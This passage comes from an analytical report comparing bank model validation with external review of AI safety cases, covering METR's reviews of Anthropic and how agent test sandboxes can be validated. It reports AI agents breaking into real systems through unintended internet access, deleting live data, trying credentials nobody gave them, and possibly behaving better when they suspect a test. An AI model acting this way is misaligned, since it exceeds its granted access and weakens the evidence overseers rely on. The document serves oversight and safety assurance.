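The European Central Bank (ECB) tried to correct the problem from outside. Between 2016 and 2021 it carried out the Targeted Review of Internal Models, with 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks. The ECB's resulting decisions added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the *risk-weighted assets* covered by the models it examined. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets, each multiplied by a weight for its risk, and the bank must hold capital equal to a percentage of the total. At the basic minimum of 8%, the increase corresponds to €22 billion of extra capital.

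Some of that increase had nothing to do with bias, because the ECB was also making practices more uniform across countries. Still, the ECB found a good deal wrong with models that banks had validated internally and that supervisors, who were outsiders with legal powers, had approved for calculating capital. The ECB's investigators spent years on the work and could question staff, inspect data and make the banks change their models.

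### Reviewing a safety case from the published text

People who review AI safety cases have usually had far less time and information. Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in April 2026, took six people about one day a week each for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

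The reviewers spent much of their effort reconstructing things that DeepMind presumably knew. DeepMind's paper on the case did not define "severe harm", and another DeepMind paper defined it only as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". The reviewers therefore adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths from a single incident. They could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini or was only a research exercise. DeepMind did not describe the environment in which Gemini would work, so the reviewers wrote their own account of how harm could occur there. They write that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information before spending more time on it.

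The review still found serious faults. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, its counterexamples included a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers could see without inside knowledge that this accident undermined the premise about ordinary oversight. But they could only call the step from the tests to deployment weakly supported, because judging it required inside knowledge. A description of the environment might have strengthened that step or refuted it.

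The reviewers also tried to stay independent of each other. Each read the safety case alone and listed concerns before the group discussed it, because people who start with a discussion tend to notice the same things. They were less independent of their method, Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. Some of the faults they list, such as the use of an either/or argument, are departures from the conventions they applied and matter less than the missing environment.

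Insiders can learn what the environment is like more easily than outsiders, but it is slow even for them. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its AI system Claude Opus 4. Over about six months, the team asked hundreds of people who would notice if the agent did something strange and how quickly they would respond. The assessment found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe depended on it. An outsider with only the finished document could hardly have guessed that this problem existed.

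### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic had an internal team check the Opus 4 assessment. It also gave METR an unredacted version and let METR request information from many parts of the company. Both reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. Bowman says external review was "tricky to set up" because Anthropic and METR had to work out what METR should ask for and how to share it.

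METR has since been more critical. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to show much about the risk. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR's review exposed the weakness of Anthropic's argument, but METR needed independent results to judge whether the conclusion was true.

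METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had less evidence to work from because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI low, mainly because the AI systems' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

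A reviewer who has only a report can check whether its conclusion follows from its evidence, but has to trust the evidence itself. This is a serious limitation when the evidence depends on an environment model. If the report states that the sandbox has no internet access, the reviewer cannot tell from reading it whether the network was misconfigured.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the October review, but it did not do so and made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows to be published. If a company commissioned ten reviews, five of them critical, and blocked four of the critical ones, the public would see five favourable reviews and one critical one. METR's published criticism is some evidence that Anthropic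 was not blocking critical reviews in this way, but a veto makes every favourable review a little less convincing.

On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories of sensitive information defined in advance, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

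METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the results of a high-access assessment. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the AI systems of mid-July had been low, but finds it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

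So METR saw far more in November than in October, but its readers had to take more on trust. That trade-off may be fair for research into how fast AI is improving, where the evidence is commercially valuable. It would be harder to justify for most environment-model errors. A competitor gains little from learning that a sandbox had an open connection or that an invented company turned out to exist, while other evaluators could check their own sandboxes for the same fault. A developer could reasonably keep a security hole secret until it has closed it, then publish the details.

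### Who pays, who has access, who can publish and who can stop a deployment

A reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others. For example, METR takes no money from Anthropic for some of its work, but it has no power to block Anthropic's deployments.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer could see | Who controlled publication | Power to stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's Model Review Group | The CIO's model and test results | The bank | Yes, by refusing approval |
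| The ECB | Models, data and staff, on site | The ECB | Yes, for calculating capital |
| Barrett and colleagues | Published documents and brief clarifications | The reviewers | No |
| METR in its October review | Anthropic's internal report | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | No |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools, much as staff do | METR, subject to redactions | No |

Payment is an imperfect guide to a checker's independence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement, which removed the most obvious incentive to please the client. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and it supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with a few tests over ten working days. The banks that the ECB supervises, however, pay compulsory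 fees for that supervision. This does little harm to the ECB's independence, because a bank cannot choose a different supervisor or withhold the fee after a bad result.

Checkers can also have social ties to the companies they check, as well as financial ones. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they are too close to Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

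It is hard to know how much these friendships matter. METR's staff have publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, which a captured reviewer probably wouldn't do. The point about authority is harder to answer. METR can publish its doubts, and customers or lawmakers may react, but often too late. METR's reviews in October and November assessed risks from AI systems that Anthropic already had in July.

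Authority is of little use, though, if reviewers don't exercise it. JPMorgan's Model Review Group could have rejected the new risk model but didn't. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, and they missed the London Whale trades despite their legal powers. Senate investigators criticised the OCC for not following up the Chief Investment Office's repeated breaches of its risk limits or questioning the model that halved the office's reported risk. Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of resident bank examiners, but METR has none of their legal powers.

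According to Anthropic, the AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company can presumably drop an auditor it has hired. The pledge also does not by itself let auditors stop a deployment, so that power would have to come from the contract, the company's own rules or the law.

The auditors will also need the right expertise. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, warns in the EconoTimes article that an evaluator who tests only the AI system may miss the effect of the software around it. An auditor who tests that software without looking at what it is connected to could make a similar mistake.

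### When an outsider builds the environment

An outside firm that built a test environment is not an independent check on it. Anthropic reports that the same partner built all the evaluations in which Anthropic's agents broke into real systems. That partner, Irregular, was independent of Anthropic, but checking the test environments would have put it in the same position as the CIO's modeller, because it had built them.

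Hiring the partner also concentrated the risk. A developer that gets many of its test environments from one firm may end up with the same mistake in several of them, just as the students' programs shared mistakes and so did the two smart-home simulators. If several developers use the same firm, their safety cases may share a fault that they can't detect by comparing results.

The need to show records to someone else did help in this case. While assembling transcripts for METR, and before METR had reviewed them, Anthropic found the runs that its first search had missed. But by then the fourth incident was seven months old. Someone outside Anthropic and Irregular could have done a simple connection test before the first run and understood the result without knowing anything about AI.

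## Which banking practices would strengthen safety cases for agents?

Banks' methods are easiest to apply to agents if the company treats its copy of the live site as the thing to validate, because the copy yields a harm rate that the company can later check.

Several published proposals instead put the AI system in the place of the bank's model. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) adapts SR 11-7 to text-generating systems, so that validators examine prompts when assessing conceptual soundness and look for false statements when analysing outcomes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) extends the same guidance to agents that make financial decisions, and warns that effective challenge loses its value if reviewers lack any one of competence, incentive or influence.

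*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes something closer to a release gate. A company first writes down what an agent may do, which rules it must follow and how independently it may act. The more independence the agent has, the more tests it must take and the higher the pass mark. The resulting certificate covers one version of the agent and gives a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. In a pilot covering banking, insurance and healthcare, tests generated from a structured description of each industry covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented user types.

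*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of developers of the most capable AI systems, partly on whether outsiders validate the company's account of how harm could occur. Such an account is a kind of environment model, so validating it is close to what a bank's validators do. One company scored 0% on this criterion because its policy mentions outside help only in general terms.

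### Nine practices

| Practice | Version for agents | Evidence for it | Where it breaks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every copy, simulator and assumption, ranked by how much of the safety claim depends on it | Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of runs with internet access | It omits whatever nobody thought of | Adopt; it costs little |
| Written assumptions | Give each assumption an owner and a check that could prove it false | Unchecked assumptions contributed to the sandbox incidents of 2026 | Owners may sign without checking | Adopt first |
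| Paired comparison | Run the same jobs on the copy and the live site, with limits fixed in advance | Real lights exposed false clearances in a smart-home simulator | It says little about harms that never occur in the pairs | Adopt for common events |
| Worst case for unobserved features | Assume that an unchecked password opens the live database | PocketOS; otherwise an analogy with Basel's rule on missing prices | Applied to every difference, it forbids almost all work | Adopt for irreversible harms |
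| Challengers | Ask a second team for jobs that pass on the copy and would fail on the live site | Mixed, because separate programs and simulators share mistakes | Both teams may omit the same feature | Use to find faults; give little credit for agreement |
| Margins | Raise the estimated harm rate to allow for errors in the copy | Banks use them, but partly set them by judgement | A missing feature gives no basis for the amount | Secondary |
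| Limited permissions | Allow only reversible actions, on a limited number of jobs, until validation is complete | They limit the loss even if the copy is badly wrong | The limits may themselves have gaps | Adopt; the most valuable |
| Forced revalidation | Repeat the checks after a new agent version, tool, permission or incident | AISI kept an old judgement about internet access as agents improved | Slow changes trigger nothing | Adopt, with automatic checks |
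| Validators who can block release | Give someone outside the launch team access to the live system and a veto | Banks' models often favour the bank, but JPMorgan's reviewers did not use their veto | A veto is useless without time and information | Adopt, and check whether they ever use it |

Limited permissions rank highest because they help even when the copy is wrong in a way nobody has imagined. Paired comparison can also reveal unexpected errors, but only if they are common enough to appear in the pairs. The other practices mostly depend on someone thinking of the right question.

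A validator can rank the items in the inventory by how much the harm rate could rise if each were wrong. If the simulated customers write longer messages than real ones do, the rate may rise slightly. If an old file contains a live password, one job could destroy the whole database. The Federal Reserve and OCC also advise banks to assess the combined risk of models that share assumptions. By the same reasoning, a sandbox that supports twenty safety cases needs a much stricter check than any single case would justify.

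Margins deserve less weight in safety cases for agents than they get in banking. A company can reasonably double an estimated rate of time-outs, because it has seen time-outs on both the real site and the copy and knows roughly how far the two rates can differ. But doubling a deletion rate of zero still gives zero. The company could add a fixed amount instead, but if the copy lacks the passwords that make deletion possible, measurements on the copy can't show how large that amount should be.

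### A coding agent, before and after

The company with the booking website can show how the practices work together. All the figures in this example are invented.

The company claims that its coding agent will wrongly delete data in fewer than 1 job in 1,000. The agent ran 30,000 jobs on the copy without a wrongful deletion, which puts the rate there below 1 in 10,000. That is less than a tenth of the claimed limit, but the company has no evidence that the live site behaves like the copy.

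A validator outside the launch team lists the assumptions and ranks "there is no working password the agent can reach" first. The engineer who owns that assumption searches the live site's files and finds two working passwords. The validator blocks the launch until the company has cancelled both.

The validator also rereads the old logs. In 150 of the 30,000 jobs, the agent tried a password that nobody had given it. The attempts did no harm because the passwords on the copy open nothing, so the test had scored all 150 jobs as clean.

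The company now lets the agent start work on the live site, but only for 600 jobs and only through a gateway, a program that checks each command before passing it to the database. The gateway rejects any password except the agent's own and holds every deletion until an employee has matched it to a customer's request. A person handles any type of job that the tests did not cover.

The company counts a job as a warning if the agent tries a password it was not given or orders a deletion that nobody requested. The copy predicts a warning in 1 job out of 200, or 3 in 600. Before the first live job, the validator fixes the limits. Five or six warnings will require an investigation, and seven or more will disqualify the copy as evidence. If warnings are independent, the upper limit has these odds:

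| True rate of warnings | Expected in 600 jobs | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| As the copy predicts | 3 | 3% |
| Twice the prediction | 6 | 39% |
| Four times the prediction | 12 | 95% |

A limit that rarely rejects a good copy will often accept one that is wrong by a factor of two, as with Basel's traffic lights. That is a reason to investigate at five warnings instead of waiting for seven.

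Suppose the agent produces six warnings in 600 live jobs, and the investigation finds that four of them began with old files of a kind the copy lacks. The engineers add such files to the copy and must then test its new prediction against a fresh set of live jobs. In the meantime, the safety case uses the live figure, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 2%.

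The company also needs to know how often the gateway fails. Engineers send 300 forbidden commands through it, aimed at disposable records, and it stops them all. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such commands is below 1%. The chance of a wrongful deletion in one job is then at most

$$0.02 \times 0.01 + u = 0.0002 + u$$

where $u$ is the chance of a deletion by any route that bypasses the gateway. The two measured limits each hold at the 95% level, so both hold together at the 90% level or better.

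| Part of the argument | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 wrongful deletion in 1,000 jobs | The same, for this version of the agent, on tested types of job, behind the gateway |
| Evidence | 30,000 clean jobs on the copy | 600 live jobs, 300 attacks on the gateway and a search for passwords |
| Main premise | The live site behaves like the copy | No deletion can bypass the gateway |
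| If the copy is wrong | The agent may delete live data | The gateway should still stop most deletions |
| Decision to launch | The launch team | A validator with a veto |

The claim now holds if $u$ is below 0.0008. The 600 live jobs are too few to show that, because the company would need 3,750 clean ones. It has to rely on the design instead, showing that the agent's computer has no other connection to the database and testing for one before each job. The new argument is better mainly because an engineer can check its main premise in an afternoon, while nobody could finish checking that the copy resembles the live site in every way that matters.

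Several doubts remain. The agent at PocketOS deleted data through the hosting company, a route that a gateway in front of the database would not cover. The claim also leaves out records ruined by overwriting. The engineers chose the 300 forbidden commands, and an agent might think of others. Employees who approve hundreds of correct deletions may stop reading the requests. An agent that notices the gateway may also think it is being tested, so its 600 supervised jobs may be weak evidence of what it would do once the gateway is gone.

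### Objections

Severe harms are too rare to backtest. A company would lose its customers before it saw enough wrongful deletions to check its estimate, and Basel abandons ordinary backtesting for 1-in-1,000-year losses for a similar reason. The usual alternative is to count precursors, which are more common than the harm and tend to come before it, like the warnings in the example. These counts are useful but can mislead. Suppose the old version of an agent tries a forbidden password in 10 jobs out of 1,000, and 1% of those attempts end in a deletion. A more skilful version tries in only 2 jobs out of 1,000, but 10% of its attempts end in a deletion. Warnings have fallen by 80%, but deletions have doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 jobs.

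Some harms also give no warning. An agent that misreads an ordinary request and uses its own password to delete the wrong customer's record has done nothing unusual beforehand. Companies can improve their odds of seeing a warning by testing agents in conditions where precursors are more likely. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so a test with many time-outs and broken connections should produce more warnings than a test with few. The company then has to correct for how rare those conditions are in real work.

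Another objection is that capital can absorb a bank's loss but cannot restore a deleted medical record or undo an attack on a stranger's computer. The nearest substitute for capital is to restrict what the agent may do, and Tuan and Sanyal's scale of autonomy would suit this. At its lowest level, a person approves every action, and at the next, a person approves a plan. Above that, the agent acts within set bounds and asks when it is unsure, and at the top it acts alone and reports afterwards. A company could decide in advance that seven warnings automatically move the agent down one level, much as ten exceptions raise a bank's multiplier.

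The restriction would also give the company a reason to improve its copy, because an agent that needs constant approval saves less work. But capital covers a loss after it happens, whatever the cause, whereas a restriction has to block the particular action that would cause the loss, which someone must first identify. An agent is also hard to restrict when its harmful output looks like its useful output. If an agent writes research papers, for example, no permission setting can block the misleading ones and allow the rest.

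*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that model-risk management largely assumes a validated model will stay stable between reviews. A bank might allow a year between reviews, and an AI developer may replace an agent several times in that year. This is a good reason not to rely on fixed dates alone to trigger a review, but a new agent does not invalidate all the earlier evidence. The search for live passwords and the test of the network connection remain valid because they concern the site. The count of warnings has to start again, and reviewers have to recheck any assumption about what the agent can or will do, such as AISI's assumption that agents would use the internet only to fetch tools.

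Automation can speed up the repeat checks. The company should start with fixed scripts, which run the same tests in the same way every time. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) warns that comparisons with manual validation can make improvements look like the work of an AI agent when they come from digitised records and ordinary automatic tests. It also says that an agent that helps validators must never gain the authority to waive a test or approve a model.

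Live jobs are harder to speed up. If the company gives its agent 20 jobs a day, 600 jobs take a month. If the developer releases a new version every three weeks, the company will never have enough evidence about the latest one. It could stay with an older version or keep the gateway in place indefinitely. Both options have drawbacks, and commercial pressure will push the company towards assuming instead that the new version is at least as safe as the last. The US guidance on using a bank's model before validation is complete is a precedent for keeping the gateway, but not for skipping the validation.

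The last objection is that paperwork can conceal poor understanding. JPMorgan's flawed risk model had passed a formal review. Similarly, Singh and colleagues argue that taking part in a "regulatory sandbox", where authorities supervise trials of new products, may make a process look legitimate without supplying any technical evidence. The objection applies most strongly to the inventory and the written assumptions, because a company can produce both without accessing the live site.

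One remedy is to test the validators. Tuan and Sanyal measured their test scenarios against 25 injected faults. A company could similarly hide a working but harmless password on the live site, or open a connection from the sandbox to a dummy server, and see whether the validators notice. If they miss most of the planted faults, their approval means little. Even if they find them all, they may still miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant. But finding a planted fault at least requires someone to look at the system, which signing a form does not.

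### Rules written for simulators

Engineers who rely on simulators for physical products have rules that address this problem more directly than bank guidance does. In medicine, the main standard is V&V 40, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). "V&V" stands for verification, which means checking whether the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which means checking whether the results match reality. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, builds on the standard in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) and defines credibility as trust in a computational model's ability to predict.

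The consultancy StarFish Medical describes the FDA's method as a nine-step process that begins with how the manufacturer will use the model and what could go wrong. The required evidence then depends on the risk. For example, a simulation of whether a heart implant will crack matters less and can be less accurate if laboratory tests on real implants already support the claim that it won't, but the simulation needs much stronger support if it is the only evidence and a crack could kill the patient. The same reasoning would have cast doubt on the company's copy from the start, because the company's only evidence was 30,000 jobs run on it.

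The method has limits for agents. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. A sandbox in which an AI system plays the tools would probably fall outside it, as it would fall outside SR 26-2. Physics also gives engineers a reason to trust a simulation slightly beyond tested conditions, but no physical law predicts what a former employee left in an old file. An agent may also behave better because it suspects a test, a problem that doesn't arise with implants.

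The rules for automated driving come closer. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum established a global technical regulation for driverless vehicles, with support from the US, China and the EU among others, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the sessions, *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They must also run an audited safety management system and monitor the vehicles after sale. An amendment from the same month requires them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

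The global regulation is not binding by itself. The US road-safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that each country decides how much of it to adopt. The forum also adopted a parallel regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. That regulation starts in January 2027, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software. Assessors will check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough situations, so a manufacturer can't use more simulated miles to fill a gap that only road tests can reveal.

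An EU regulation from 2022 on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, shows in detail what a credibility assessment can involve. Much of it resembles the banking practices, applied to a simulator:

- The manufacturer ranks its simulation tools by the consequences for human safety and by how much their results influence the driving system.
- It justifies the difference it will tolerate between simulation and reality, for the particular purpose of the test.
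- It estimates the uncertainty in the results, where possible by comparing different modelling approaches, and adds safety margins to match.
- It reports every year on the vehicles in use, and must show no inconsistency with the safety performance assessed before sale.

The authority that approves the vehicle may also run physical tests of the complete set of tools. For agents, a similar power would let a reviewer test a sandbox's connections directly. On this point the driving rules fit agents better than SR 26-2, under which reviewers work for the bank or for someone it has hired. They also fit better because they protect people outside the company and require a model to be accurate for a stated purpose rather than good in general.

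The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US car industry group, supported the UN draft regulation overall but called its section on simulation "extremely prescriptive" because it extends to the qualifications of individual staff. The group also objected that the draft gives no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticizes the EU rules for almost the opposite reason, that they are general and qualitative. Both criticisms can be fair, because rules can demand many documents without stating how closely a simulator must match the road. The simulation engineer Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, suggests that the UN draft avoids a fixed accuracy threshold because simulators are so hard to compare. In May a UN workshop on wider use of virtual testing still listed safety margins and levels of credibility among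 the issues to be agreed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) argues that agreement between simulation and reality supports claims only about the scenarios compared, and that any claim beyond them needs its own justification. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* adds that five existing frameworks, including the EU's, assess single simulation models and do not extend easily to several connected models. An agent's test environment usually connects several parts, such as a copied database, simulated users and a network that may or may not lead outside the environment. Each part can pass its own check even if the connections between them are wrong.

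Bank rules are stronger than the EU driving rules on what happens after a bad result. Basel sets the limit and the penalty in advance, so a bank cannot excuse a bad result afterwards. Under the driving rules, the manufacturer proposes the tolerance and the authority judges whether its justification is good enough. A developer could use the driving rules to decide what evidence an agent's sandbox needs, and follow Basel by setting a fixed limit on disagreement and automatically reducing the agent's permissions when disagreement exceeds that limit.
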